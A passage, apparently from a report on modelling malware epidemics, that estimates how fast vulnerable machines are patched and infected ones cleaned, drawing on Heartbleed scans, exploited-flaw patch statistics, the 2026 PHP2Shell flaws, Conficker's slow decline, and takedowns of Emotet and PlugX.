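where CV is the standard deviation of T divided by its mean. Knight, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies*, use this result in a public-health setting, where surveys reach only the people currently in sex work. A constant removal rate makes CV equal to 1, so the snapshot mean is twice the true one.

Often researchers know only how long each infection has lasted so far, which is on average half its total duration. If the removal rate is constant, this underestimate cancels the error from sampling too many long infections, and the mean time so far equals the true mean. If durations vary more widely, the two errors do not cancel. In the example, the mean time so far is 33 days, while the true mean is five. Knight and colleagues estimated a mean duration of 2.1 years for Africa, compared with 5.5 years in an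 earlier review. One of that review's methods was to double reported durations, which corrects for unfinished spells but not for the excess of long ones.

Following the machines in the snapshot over time does not solve the problem. Over the next 30 days, owners in the example would clean 49 of the 100 machines, and the 100 machines together would spend about 1,990 machine-days infected. Dividing 49 by 1,990 gives a constant-rate estimate of 0.025 per day, or a mean of 41 days, which is eight times too long. The 55-day estimate from the first example may also be too long if those machines were already infected when the study began.

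Knight and colleagues advise calculating exit rates from new cases, which for malware means following machines from the day of infection. When the total number of infected machines is stable, dividing it by the number newly infected per day also gives the average length of an infection. Here 100/20 gives the correct five days. But this estimate is sensitive to missing the newest infections, and a network telescope that takes hours to detect a slow bot will miss some of them.

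### Gaps between scans

If a scan finds a machine infected on 1 March and the next scan finds it clean on 8 March, the malware was removed sometime that week. Using the date of the clean scan overstates the length of the infection by about half a week on average, and using the date of the last infected scan understates it by about the same amount. This error is small for an infection that lasts 55 days, but for one that lasts three days it is about as long as the infection itself.

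With a constant rate, exact dates are unnecessary. If a share p of the machines is still infected after a gap of length Δ, then

γ = −ln(p)/Δ

When 20% remain after seven days, γ is 0.23 per day, twice what dividing the cleaned 80% by seven days would give.

More frequent scans date removals more precisely. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* scanned every site four times a day, which dates each correction to within about six hours. But its survival analysis allows only one correction per site and assumes that it lasts, whereas malware can return within minutes. After Çetin and colleagues cleared Mirai from devices in a laboratory by rebooting them, most of the devices were reinfected within an hour. Such a device would look continuously infected in daily scans even if its owner rebooted it every night.

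A missing record does not prove removal either, since an infected device can go unseen for days. Çetin and colleagues measured cleanup over 14 days, then watched for another 21. In that second period, 34 customers (15%) appeared in the infection data, and the researchers counted all of them as never cleaned. Some had probably removed Mirai and been reinfected, so this choice makes the estimated removal rate too low, if anything. It is still better than counting every device missing from the data as clean.

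### Judging a published rate

A removal rate depends first on what counts as removed. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, written for the company that supplied the data, Abbasi (2026) gives a median of nine days from detection to closure, with 35% still open 28 days after a flaw joined the list. The units probably explain much of the difference. Abbasi counts instances, so one flaw on 100 machines counts 100 times, whereas an organisation that has patched 99 of those machines has not fully fixed the flaw. Abbasi's two figures are also measured from different events, the first from detection and the second from listing. A model that tracks individual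 machines needs the rate per instance, measured from when the machine becomes vulnerable or infected.

The next check is whether the figure leaves out flaws that were never fixed. If organisations fixed only 26% of the flaws, more than half were still open, so the median over all flaws cannot be 43 days. The 43 days presumably describe only the flaws that organisations fixed. Tenable's *What is the lifespan of a vulnerability* excludes vulnerabilities that nobody ever fixed, on the grounds that they "can skew the overall results". Its survival curve must therefore eventually reach zero, even if many flaws are never fixed.

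Missing second tests can change the estimate just as much. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes a service that lets people test their home networks for infected devices. Of the 67 users who tested again at least a day after a detection, 59 (88%) were clean. But the service had notified 171 users of infections, and the other 104 had no valid second test. The clean share of all notified users could therefore be anywhere from 35%, if none of those 104 were clean, to 95%, if all of them were.

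Leaving out open cases can create a false trend. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) examined how long software makers took to release patches for flaws disclosed between 2009 and 2024. Patch times seem to get shorter in recent years, but the paper warns that the data leave out flaws without a patch and that recent flaws have had less time to show a long delay.

The estimate also depends on whether the reported figure is a mean or a median. If the removal rate is constant, the mean is 1.44 times the median and γ can be calculated from either. If it isn't constant, the median shows only how long it took to clean the first half of the devices. The median infected time in Çetin and colleagues' unnotified group was 66 hours, which converts to a γ of 0.25 per day. At that rate, 3% of the devices would still be infected after 14 days, but 26% were. R0 depends on the mean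 infected time, so a modeller who used this median would make the malware look much easier to stop than it was.

Plotting the survival curve on a logarithmic scale shows whether a single γ can describe the data, because a constant removal rate gives a straight line with slope −γ. Cyentia's *Survival in Application Security* reports that developers had closed 25% of 6.3 million flaws in companies' applications by day 21, 50% by day 121 and 75% by day 472. At a constant rate that matched the 50% point, they would have closed 25% by day 50 and 75% by day 242. The average removal rate instead falls from 0.014 per day before the first point to 0.004 between the first and second, and 0.002 between the second and third. No single γ fits this curve, possibly because the data mix flaws that are fixed quickly with flaws that are fixed slowly.

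A straight-line decline in the total number of infected machines, plotted on a logarithmic scale, is weaker evidence about the removal rate. Conficker's decline was close to straight in many countries, but the slope gives the net rate of change, r. The removal rate, γ, is higher than the rate of decline by the rate of new infections.

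## How fast vulnerable machines are patched

Patching is easier to measure than cleanup. A researcher can often check whether a server has a known flaw by sending it one harmless message, and a fast scanner can send that message to every IPv4 address in a night. The best-documented case is Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw disclosed on 7 April 2014. Within three days, at least three groups were counting vulnerable servers across the internet. Their repeated counts give estimates of ρ, the rate at which owners patch susceptible machines.

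### The Heartbleed flaw and the scans for it

Web servers use OpenSSL to encrypt connections. Its heartbeat feature lets either end check that the other is still there. One end sends a message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. OpenSSL versions released from March 2012 onwards did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a short message, state its length as 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or the server's private encryption key. The patch makes the server ignore any request whose stated length exceeds the message's actual length.

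Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, tested servers with an empty heartbeat request. A patched server ignores it, while a vulnerable one replies with a few bytes of random padding, so the test detects the flaw without reading private data. A bug in their scanner marked servers as safe when the test timed out. By comparing two full scans a week apart, they estimated that between 6.5% and 10.5% of hosts were wrongly marked as safe, with no pattern by address. As with counts of infected machines, a steady undercount like this barely affects the rate of decline.

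The team started scanning 48 hours after the disclosure, when many sites had already installed the patch, so they had to estimate how many were vulnerable at the start. They looked at those of the million most popular websites that accept encrypted (HTTPS) connections. In the first scan, 60% of these sites supported heartbeats, and 91% of those ran server software known to be affected. If all of them had been vulnerable, the initial share was about 55%, which is the upper bound. The lower bound comes from a survey made before the disclosure, in which 32.6% of sites supported newer versions of the encryption protocol that OpenSSL first supported in the release that introduced the flaw. Of these, 72.7% ran affected server software, which gives 24%.

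The vulnerable share fell from somewhere between 24% and 55% to 11.5% in the two days before the first scan, a half-life of 21 to 46 hours. The biggest sites were patched faster. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, five still were after 22 hours, and none were after 48. Some of them had advance warning. Google had discovered the flaw and patched its own servers on 21 March, and the network company CloudFlare patched on 31 March, whereas Cisco, Juniper and the makers of Ubuntu Linux learned of it at the public disclosure.

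### Half-lives from one day to several years

Later scans gave much longer half-lives. *Heartbleed*, by meatwad and bl4ckt0ts (2014) of Kudelski Security, reports scans of all public addresses on four consecutive days. The scans found 1,762,470 vulnerable machines on 10 April and 1,465,879 on 13 April, which gives a half-life of 11 days. But the daily decline slowed from 9% to 6% to 2%, so the last two scans alone give a half-life of 29 days. Those two scans fell on a Saturday and a Sunday, which may explain part of the slowdown.

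Robert Graham of the firm Errata Security tracked the flaw for longer. His *600,000 servers vulnerable to heartbleed* (2014) gives 615,268 vulnerable machines for the night of 8 April, and his *300k servers vulnerable to Heartbleed one month later* (2014) gives 318,239 for 8 May, a half-life of 32 days. His *300k vulnerable to Heartbleed two months later* (2014) gives 309,197 for 20 June. At the pace from May to June, the number would take 2.8 years to halve. Graham concluded that people had "stopped even trying to patch" and that the remaining decline would come from replacing old systems.

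The device search engine Shodan found 238,000 systems vulnerable to Heartbleed in November 2015 and about 200,000 in January 2017 (Paganini, 2017, *Roughly 200,000 Devices still affected by the Heartbleed vulnerability*).

| Count | Period | Change | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues, popular sites | 7–9 April 2014 | 24–55% to 11.5% | 21 to 46 hours |
| meatwad and bl4ckt0ts, all addresses | 10–13 April | 1,762,470 to 1,465,879 | 11 days |
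| Durumeric and colleagues, all HTTPS servers | 9–22 April | 6.0% to 4.6% | 34 days |
| Same | 22–23 April | 4.6% to 2.6% | 29 hours |
| Same | 23 April–4 June | 2.6% to 1.9% | 93 days |
| Errata Security, all addresses | 8 April–8 May | 615,268 to 318,239 | 32 days |
| Same | 8 May–20 June | 318,239 to 309,197 | 2.8 years |
| Paganini, Shodan counts | Nov 2015–Jan 2017 | 238,000 to about 200,000 | 4 to 5 years |

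A single half-life for Heartbleed depends mostly on the dates of the two scans used to calculate it, because the patching rate falls with time. The quickest owners patch in the first days, and those who remain are slower. Other vulnerabilities also linger. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear* reports that over 240,000 machines were still open to BlueKeep, a Windows flaw from 2019, after a year in which the number had fallen considerably.

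Graham's figures may overstate how fast machines were patched, because his May scan got fewer replies. In April, 28.6 million machines answered the scan with an encrypted connection, but only 22 million did in May. Graham suspected that some networks had recognised the scan as an attack and blocked it, or that congestion at the internet provider had caused some replies to be lost. If the missing machines were vulnerable as often as the others, the May count of vulnerable machines would have been about 413,000 and the half-life 52 days.

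Graham's scans could also have understated how fast machines were patched. The April count is only about a third of what the other two groups found one or two days later, so the scan evidently missed most vulnerable machines. Graham also found about 1 million machines with heartbeats enabled in April and 1.5 million in May, and attributed the increase to owners who had first switched heartbeats off and then switched them on again after installing the patch. But Durumeric and colleagues note that switching heartbeats off meant recompiling OpenSSL, which was probably more work than installing the patch. Perhaps the May scan detected a larger share of the machines that were there. If so, the number of vulnerable machines fell faster than Graham's counts suggest. The university team's samples support this, implying a half-life of between 17 and 24 days over the same month.

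### What the totals hide

The sudden drop on 22 and 23 April came from a handful of hosting companies. One of them, Minotavar Computers, ran 1.7% of all HTTPS servers but 18.5% of the vulnerable ones, and it patched them all within about a day. Ten networks held 57% of the vulnerable servers in the first scan. Patching two million machines therefore involves far fewer than two million independent decisions, and a confidence interval that treats each machine as independent will be much too narrow. A modeller would do better to treat ρ here as a few large steps on top of a slow decline.

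Where new vulnerable machines appeared while others were being fixed, the patching rate was higher than the net decline, just as new infections hide cleanup in a count of infected machines. Yngve Pettersen, a developer at Opera Software, repeatedly tested about 500,000 servers. According to Help Net Security's *A month after Heartbleed, many servers are still vulnerable*, 20% of those that failed the latest test had passed an earlier one. Some of these were different servers that had taken over an old address. Pettersen thought that in other cases, administrators under pressure to do something had upgraded a safe old version to a newer one that still had the flaw. Pettersen later withdrew separate findings about one manufacturer's equipment because of a faulty test.

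Durumeric and colleagues also followed individual sites, which provides a check on this for the popular ones. Of those vulnerable on 9 April, 73% had the patch a month later. The total share of vulnerable sites fell by the same 73%, from 11.5% to 3.1%, but over eight weeks, so evidently few more sites were patched in the second month.

Installing the patch did not undo an earlier theft, just as patching a machine does not remove malware already on it. An attacker who had copied a server's private key could keep impersonating the site until the owner replaced the certificate for that key. Only 10% of the popular sites that were vulnerable on 9 April replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those that did kept the same key, which made the replacement useless.

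In 2008, before Heartbleed, researchers discovered that the OpenSSL package in Debian, a version of Linux, had been choosing encryption keys from only a few hundred thousand possibilities, so an attacker could list them all. Yilek and colleagues tracked the repair with daily scans. Durumeric and colleagues later compared it with the response to Heartbleed, counting all servers with the same certificate as one unit because the same owner probably ran them. Owners patched Heartbleed somewhat faster than they had replaced the weak Debian keys, and they stayed ahead over the following months. But they replaced certificates more slowly after Heartbleed. Every key affected by the Debian flaw was certainly bad, while a key affected by Heartbleed was bad only if somebody had stolen it.

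The comparison starts 8.7 days after each disclosure and sets both curves to the same value at that point. It therefore leaves out the first week, when Heartbleed patching was fastest. For Code Red, the million-plus downloads of Microsoft's patch are weaker evidence, since an administrator could install one download on many servers or on none.

### An experiment in telling owners

Three weeks after the disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues began writing to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, in a way that let them measure the effect. They started from a full scan on 24 April and looked up the registered abuse-complaint address for each vulnerable server. They excluded printers, firewalls and other embedded devices, many of which had no patch that an administrator could install. They also excluded about 60,000 hosts registered to two organisations that did not manage the machines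 themselves. That left roughly 150,000 hosts and 4,600 contacts.

The team split the contacts at random into two halves. Group A received an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable hosts and a link to a recovery guide. Group B received the same email on 7 May and served as the control group until then. The team rescanned the listed hosts every eight hours.

| Share of contacts with at least one host patched | Group A (notified) | Group B (not yet notified) |
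|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| After 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The difference after eight days is the study's well-known 47% increase in patching. It is very unlikely to be due to chance. Group B caught up once it was emailed too, and both groups levelled off at around 57% patched. If anything, the figures understate the effect of a delivered email, because nearly 200 of the 2,308 messages to group A bounced.

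A modeller should not multiply ρ by 1.47, however. A contact counted as patching once it had fixed a single host, and the average contact had more than 30. The experiment measured how many operators began, and the number of machines they fixed may have risen by more or less than that. The two units can give wildly different answers. When the team compared its full scans of 24 April and 1 May, only 0.36% of the vulnerable servers it could retest had been fixed in the week, which is a half-life of nearly four years. In the eight days from 28 April, more than a quarter of the contacts in the control group had fixed something. (The 0.36% is probably too low, since the comparison covered only servers that still had the same certificate and so left out owners who had patched and replaced it.)

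The emails seem to have worked by telling operators which of their machines were vulnerable. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed and had done something about it before the email came. Most said their remaining vulnerable hosts were either servers they did not control or ones their own scans must have missed. This is a small sample of volunteers, but their answers fit the fact that some machines were still vulnerable after three weeks of worldwide news coverage.

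### How fast companies patch exploited flaws

Heartbleed was an emergency, but most patching is routine. *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019) shows why routine patching takes time. Drawing on surveys and interviews with over 100 system administrators, it divides an update into five stages: learning that it exists, deciding whether to install it, preparing, deploying it, and dealing with whatever breaks afterwards. An update can stall at any stage, and many machines fall well behind on routine updates. *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* (Censys, 2026) found that in June 2026, fewer than 22% of the websites that displayed their version of Yoast, a popular plugin, had the 27 May release, and 60% were at least two releases behind.

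The best recent figures for companies concern the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws and took a median of 43 days, based on data from more than 13,000 organisations. A year earlier, the figures were 38% and 32 days, CyberScoop reported. The machine-level records that Abbasi describes show the same decline after two years of improvement.

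| Year | Instances of listed flaws | Fixed before listing | Still open 28 days after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | not given | 45% |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 16.6% | 27% |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 12.1% | 35% |

The 2025 total includes instances that companies fixed before the government listed the flaw, so about 88% were open on the day of listing. A fall from 88% to 35% in 28 days implies a half-life of 21 days, or a ρ of 0.033 per day. The same calculation for 2024 gives a half-life of 17 days. Abbasi expects about 9% of the 2025 instances to stay open under current working practices.

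In 2025, companies closed about 343 million instances within 28 days of listing, up from 216 million the year before. That is a 59% increase, but the total number of instances grew by 78%, so a smaller share was closed within 28 days. The median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days, so the slowdown was among the slower closures. This looks like a queue, in which each machine waits longer when more of them need attention. The models described so far give every susceptible machine the same ρ however many others are waiting, which may be wrong for an attacker who uses many flaws at once.

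The number of instances may also have grown because Qualys, which supplied the data, gained customers, or because the government listed flaws in more widely used software. Qualys also sells automated patching, the remedy Abbasi recommends. The fall in the share fixed is harder to dismiss because Verizon's figures per organisation moved in the same direction, though Qualys supplied data for those as well.

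### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind a large share of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. A worm could use flaws like these to spread, unlike Heartbleed, which only leaked memory.

Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. A description of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and the official fix followed the next day. CrowdSec, which runs a shared network of web firewalls, reports in *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) that it blocked its first such request at 10:37 UTC on 21 October, more than three hours before the fix. Its filter for these attacks had been running for only 24 minutes, so it could hardly have caught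 anything earlier.

Durumeric and colleagues searched stored traffic from four networks and found the first attempt to exploit Heartbleed 21.5 hours after its disclosure. So in 2014 the owners of the largest sites could patch before most attackers had started, but in 2026 nobody had that chance except those who already knew of the flaws. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but the difference fits another of Verizon's findings. For the first time in nearly 20 years of its reports, exploiting flaws was the most common way for attackers to get in, ahead of using stolen passwords, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

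An attempted attack doesn't necessarily lead to an infection, though. CrowdSec saw 1,187 addresses send PHP2Shell requests in five days, but no mass exploitation. By the end of that period, the number of new addresses was steady at about 130 a day. No public attack code yet worked reliably against a standard PHP installation. Operators of a Mirai botnet had joined the attacks by 23 October, but Kovacs knew of no confirmed break-ins at that point (*Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, 2026). Soon afterwards, a researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server that someone had set up as a challenge, with $2,000 in Bitcoin as bait. Counts of attempts can also overstate the number of attacks, because many attempts come from people checking their own sites. Of the 5,948 Heartbleed attempts that three of the monitored networks recorded in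 April 2014, two thirds came from one public testing service.

*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. In *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026), a developer reports that one team secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours. Deniz credits a tool that already recorded each server's PHP version and could upgrade the servers automatically. Slower teams have less reason to write about their experience, so this account is evidence of how fast patching can be, but little evidence of the average speed.

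Measuring the average is harder than it was for Heartbleed. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* follows individual services and records the day a scan first finds a fixed version in place of an affected one, so new arrivals don't hide the patching. But it relies on the version number a server reports, whereas the Heartbleed scanners tested how the server behaved. A site behind a firewall that blocks the attack still looks vulnerable. A site on PHP 7.4, 8.0 or 8.1 might also look vulnerable even after patching, because the developers published only small source code corrections for those versions and no official release. An epidemic model may need to count both kinds of site as protected, in which case the tracker's numbers would give too low a ρ.

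### Whether AI has changed the speed

The Next Web (October 2026), in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, reported that security researchers found these flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Faster discovery does not by itself get patches installed sooner, and it can slow patching if it adds to the backlog. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that this is happening, because reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to fix them is not growing. It says some programmes that collected bug reports, such as the one for the download tool cURL, have had to close because of the backlog.

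However, the measured slowdown is not good evidence for an AI effect. It happened in 2025, before the most capable bug-finding models came out. According to CPO Magazine, Verizon's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation more to patching overload than to AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse. Automation like that of Deniz's team could raise ρ a lot for owners who have it, but it would not help with forgotten servers that are on nobody's list, which make up much of the tail.

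### What these rates would mean for an outbreak

Suppose that a worm infects 0.3 machines per infected machine per day, that owners clean infections at 0.02 per day, and that they patch at 0.021 per day. This patching rate, a half-life of 33 days, is about what the Heartbleed scans show for all HTTPS servers over the eight weeks from 9 April. By the stopping-time formula, growth ends after

ln(0.3/0.02)/0.021 ≈ 129 days

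In a network of many millions of machines, an outbreak would by then have grown from one infection to about 47,000. If the worm starts four days before the patch comes out, as the first PHP attacks did, it triples in those four days, and the peak is three times as high.

Even 129 days is optimistic, because it assumes that owners keep patching at the early rate for four months. R0 is 15 in this example, so growth stops only when the unpatched share falls below one fifteenth, or 6.7%. After eight weeks of Heartbleed patching, the unpatched share was still 32% of its level on 9 April. If the half-life then lengthens to 93 days, as in the university team's later scans, growth continues for about 265 days and the peak passes two million. With the 2.8-year half-life from Graham's last two scans, patching would take more than six years to bring the share down to 6.7%.

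If half of the machines never receive a patch, for example because no updates exist for them, patching alone never stops the growth. After everyone else has patched, each infected machine still infects 0.15 others per day, against a cleanup rate of 0.02, so infections double about every five days until the worm runs short of machines. The worm keeps growing as long as the unpatched share is above the 6.7% threshold. The 9% tail in the company data is above it, and between 6% and 13% of the popular websites initially vulnerable to Heartbleed were still vulnerable after two months. To stop the growth with half the machines unpatched, owners would have to clean infections at a rate above 0.15 per day, or within a week of infection on average.

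## How fast infected computers are cleaned

Cleaning up infected PCs usually takes much longer than a week. The longest record of how people clean them comes from Conficker, a 2008 Windows worm that Asghari and colleagues tracked for almost six years. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by about 0.9% per week, a half-life of about 77 weeks. Internet providers and police have removed other malware much faster, but only from the machines they could reach.

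### Why Conficker shows cleanup so clearly

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. By January 2009, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. An update to the worm in late December had also let it spread through USB drives and shared network folders with weak passwords. Conficker switched off Windows Update and popular antivirus programs and blocked security websites, so owners lost most of the usual ways to remove it.

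An ordinary botnet's count of infected machines may fall because owners are cleaning them or because the operators have moved them to another server. Conficker's operators had little influence on its count after early 2009, because by then the Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers, had largely cut them off from the infected machines. Small errors in March let the operators reach part of the botnet twice, and in April they used it to sell fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought. They later abandoned the botnet.

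All the relevant patches were also out by early 2009. From then on, the number of infected machines depended mainly on cleanup and on the worm's automatic spreading. Police arrested several people over the fake antivirus scheme in 2011, after the decline had begun. The sinkhole recorded most infected machines every day, whereas many sinkhole studies cover only a sample for a few weeks.

### A slow and nearly constant decline

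For each country, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve in two parts to the hourly address counts, after correcting them for outages and dividing by the number of broadband subscribers. Until the peak, at time tₚ, the curve follows logistic growth, which is exponential at first and then levels off towards a ceiling K:

I(t) = K / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here a is the growth rate and t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches half of K. From the peak onwards, the number shrinks exponentially from its highest value, H:

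I(t) = H × e^(−r(t − tₚ))

The rate r is the net decline, not the removal rate γ.

The curve fitted every country's data well, with R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) between 0.95 and 1. A flexible curve can easily reach such values on a smooth series, so the comparison with other models is more informative. The SIR model and a curve from reliability engineering fitted worse in almost every country, partly because they could not reproduce an abrupt turn from growth to decline.

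Countries differed far more in how many machines the worm infected than in how fast that number fell. At the peak, which most countries reached around the end of 2010, the infected share ranged from 0.01% to over 1% of broadband subscribers. The median decline was 37% per year. In the slowest countries, the rate of decline was about 0.005 per week, or 23% per year, which gives a half-life of 2.7 years. In the fastest, the number of infected machines more than halved each year. Heavily infected countries were not necessarily slow to clean up. Belarus had the fastest decline, and its peak was well above the median.

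Conficker's long tail came from a low, nearly constant rate of decline, while Heartbleed's came from a half-life that lengthened from hours to years. At the median rate for Conficker, 25% of the machines infected at the peak are still infected after three years and 6% after six, and cleaning 99% of them takes almost ten years.

The constant rate applies only to the infections that remained two years after Conficker appeared. Owners who clean their machines promptly had plenty of time to do so before the peak, so the later decline is weak evidence of how long a typical infection lasted.

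A later estimate roughly fits the same rate. Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study's data ended in September 2014, and another year of decline at 37% would leave about 600,000. Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* cites a Working Group estimate of over 600,000 addresses, though the two counts may not use the same method. Two years after that, Trend Micro's *Examining CONFICKER/DOWNAD's Impact on Legacy Systems* still described the worm as one of the world's most common kinds of malware.

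### What national anti-botnet centres achieved

Some governments and industry groups tried to speed up cleanup by setting up national anti-botnet centres. These centres collect data from sinkholes and similar sources, tell internet providers which customers have infected machines, and offer those customers removal tools and advice. Germany's centre opened in 2010. By late 2011 Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had similar schemes, and Finland had run a notification system since 2005.

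If these schemes worked, Conficker should have declined faster in the countries that had them. Asghari and colleagues checked this with a rank-sum test, ranking countries by how fast the worm declined and testing whether those with a scheme tended to rank higher or lower than the rest. The p-value was 0.54, meaning that if the schemes had no effect, a difference at least as large would occur by chance about half the time. The schemes had no visible effect on the worm's growth or peak either.

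Only about seven countries had a scheme, so the test could easily miss a modest improvement. The German centre also had little chance to affect the result because, according to its staff, much of the country's response to Conficker took place before the centre opened. Still, the data make it unlikely that the schemes multiplied the cleanup rate.

The researchers found that in 2010, retail internet providers had between 64% and 89% of the infected machines in each of these countries. Most of the machines were therefore outside company and university networks, which the schemes did not focus on.

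Alternatively, providers may have received the data and done little with it. Participants in the German and Dutch schemes said they had passed on the Conficker records. Providers may have decided that a worm without a controller was not worth the cost of contacting customers. If so, the lack of an active attacker, which makes Conficker's data easy to interpret, also slowed its cleanup, and Conficker is a poor guide to how fast people clean up malware that is still doing damage.

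Asghari and colleagues think ignoring such infections is a mistake, because a machine with Conficker is open to other malware. They point to the overlap with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet. Even the lower estimate of that overlap, 6% of addresses, is high given that each botnet had infected only a small percentage of internet subscribers.

### Piracy, poverty and old PCs

National differences in the peak were easier to explain. The researchers divided each country's peak by the market share of Windows XP and Vista, the main vulnerable versions. They then related the result to the national software piracy rate and an index of ICT development, which covers internet infrastructure, use and skills. Together these two measures accounted for 78% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). Peaks were 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy as in those with low piracy, and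 2.2 times as high in countries with low ICT development as in those with high development. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear that an update will disable their copy. This blocks both patches and automatic cleanup, and either effect could have raised the peak. The paper concludes that piracy and ICT development influenced "the spread and cleanup" of Conficker, but its regression covers only the peaks, so it does not show that they affected the later decline.

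Some infections must have ended when people bought a new computer. To see how many, the researchers compared Conficker's decline with the fall in the market share of Windows XP and Vista between January 2011 and June 2013. The two declines were only weakly correlated (0.26), and in many countries Conficker fell more slowly than the market share. The researchers infer that owners of infected machines upgraded less often than other people.

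That is plausible, but the comparison is rough. The market share of an old system also falls when people buy additional computers and keep the old ones. New Conficker infections would also slow its net decline, even if owners replaced infected machines at the normal rate.

### Automatic removal through Windows Update

Since January 2005, Microsoft has distributed a free program called the Malicious Software Removal Tool, generally releasing a new version each month through Windows Update. The tool searches for specific widespread malware, deletes it and reverses the changes the malware made, so an owner can get rid of an infection without knowing about it.

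Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool removed 16 million pieces of malware from 5.7 million computers in its first 15 months, according to the company's *Antimalware Team Releases MSRT White Paper*. Microsoft's *Windows Malicious Software Removal Tool* reports that the tool ran about 2.7 billion times on at least 270 million computers, so it removed malware from roughly one computer in 47. Microsoft's own figure of one in 311 makes sense only if it counts runs of the tool, not computers. In that case, about 8.7 million runs removed something, or 1.5 per cleaned computer, so some computers needed cleaning again in a later month.

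The tool limits how long an infection can last on a computer that receives every release. If infections start at random times and the tool recognises the malware, they last about 15 days on average. This corresponds to a γ of 0.07 per day, about 50 times Conficker's median rate of decline.

This speed applies only to computers that run the tool, and Microsoft's figures do not count the infected computers that never did. The tool could not reach computers where Conficker had switched off Windows Update or where people had turned off updates themselves. A modeller could give a high removal rate to computers with working updates and a much lower one to the rest, but should not apply the tool's speed to all of them.

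### Quarantine by internet providers

An internet provider can reach customers whose computers no longer update themselves. Some providers put infected customers in a "walled garden", a restricted connection that shows them a warning and lets them reach little except cleanup tools. M3AAWG's *Use of a Walled Garden BCP, Version 2*, an industry guideline, requires providers to offer or link to a way of removing the malware and to explain how to get out of the walled garden. The warning must also include proof that it is genuine, such as the customer's account number, because criminals use fake virus warnings.

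Quarantine immediately lowers the infection rate β in the epidemic equations, because the infected machine can no longer reach most potential victims. It also raises the removal rate γ by giving the owner a strong reason to clean the machine.

The best figures come from Çetin and colleagues' experiment with Mirai, in which 92% of quarantined customers' infections ended within 14 days. If the removal rate were constant, it would be 0.18 per day, giving a half-life of just under four days. Notifying customers only by email had no observable effect. But between 58% and 74% of infections among customers who weren't notified also ended in that time, so quarantine made removal only two to three times as fast. A restart removes Mirai but usually not PC malware, so these rates may be too high for PCs.

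The Conficker data offer some indirect evidence that providers can speed up the cleanup of PCs, even though the national comparison found no effect. The two largest Dutch providers, KPN and Ziggo, ran their own cleanup programmes. Between 2010 and 2013, the share of Dutch Conficker infections on retail providers' networks fell from 72% to 37%, while it changed by at most seven percentage points in the other countries with national schemes. The ratio of infections on retail networks to infections elsewhere in the Netherlands fell more than fourfold, from 2.6 to 0.6. This is only one country, and nobody assigned the programmes at random.

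Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored notifications and others caught Conficker again soon after removing it. Licensing rules also prevented the providers from distributing a removal tool themselves, so they had to send customers to various websites to find one. Both providers still had relatively low peak infection levels.

### Remote deletion by police and courts

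Police who control a botnet's servers can sometimes delete the malware from infected computers without the owners' help. One of the largest such operations targeted Emotet, which spread through spam emails and installed other criminals' malware on the computers it infected. In January 2021, police in several countries took over its servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, they replaced the copy of Emotet on those servers with their own file. Infected computers downloaded the file in a scheduled update and lost contact with the criminals.

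The police file also contained a timer that uninstalled Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's own clock. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the German police waited so they could collect evidence and give owners time to clean their systems completely. Emotet's operators therefore lost control of it about three months before it was uninstalled. A model of how malware spreads would date the removal to January, while a count of computers with Emotet on them would date it to April.

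A later operation targeted PlugX, a spying program that groups linked to China have used since at least 2008. One version spreads to other computers by copying itself onto USB drives. In September 2023 the French security firm Sekoia paid $7 to take over an IP address that this version contacted for commands. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes two ways to clean an infected computer from that address. The server can send a single reply that makes PlugX delete itself, but this does not clean infected USB drives. The server can instead send a small program that also cleans a USB drive if one is plugged in. Aimé and Meslay considered this second method very intrusive because the program has to move and delete files on the drive, and the operation mainly used the first.

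French authorities began the deletions on 18 July 2024, ten months after Sekoia gained control of the address. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* describes nine U.S. court warrants, the first from August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025.

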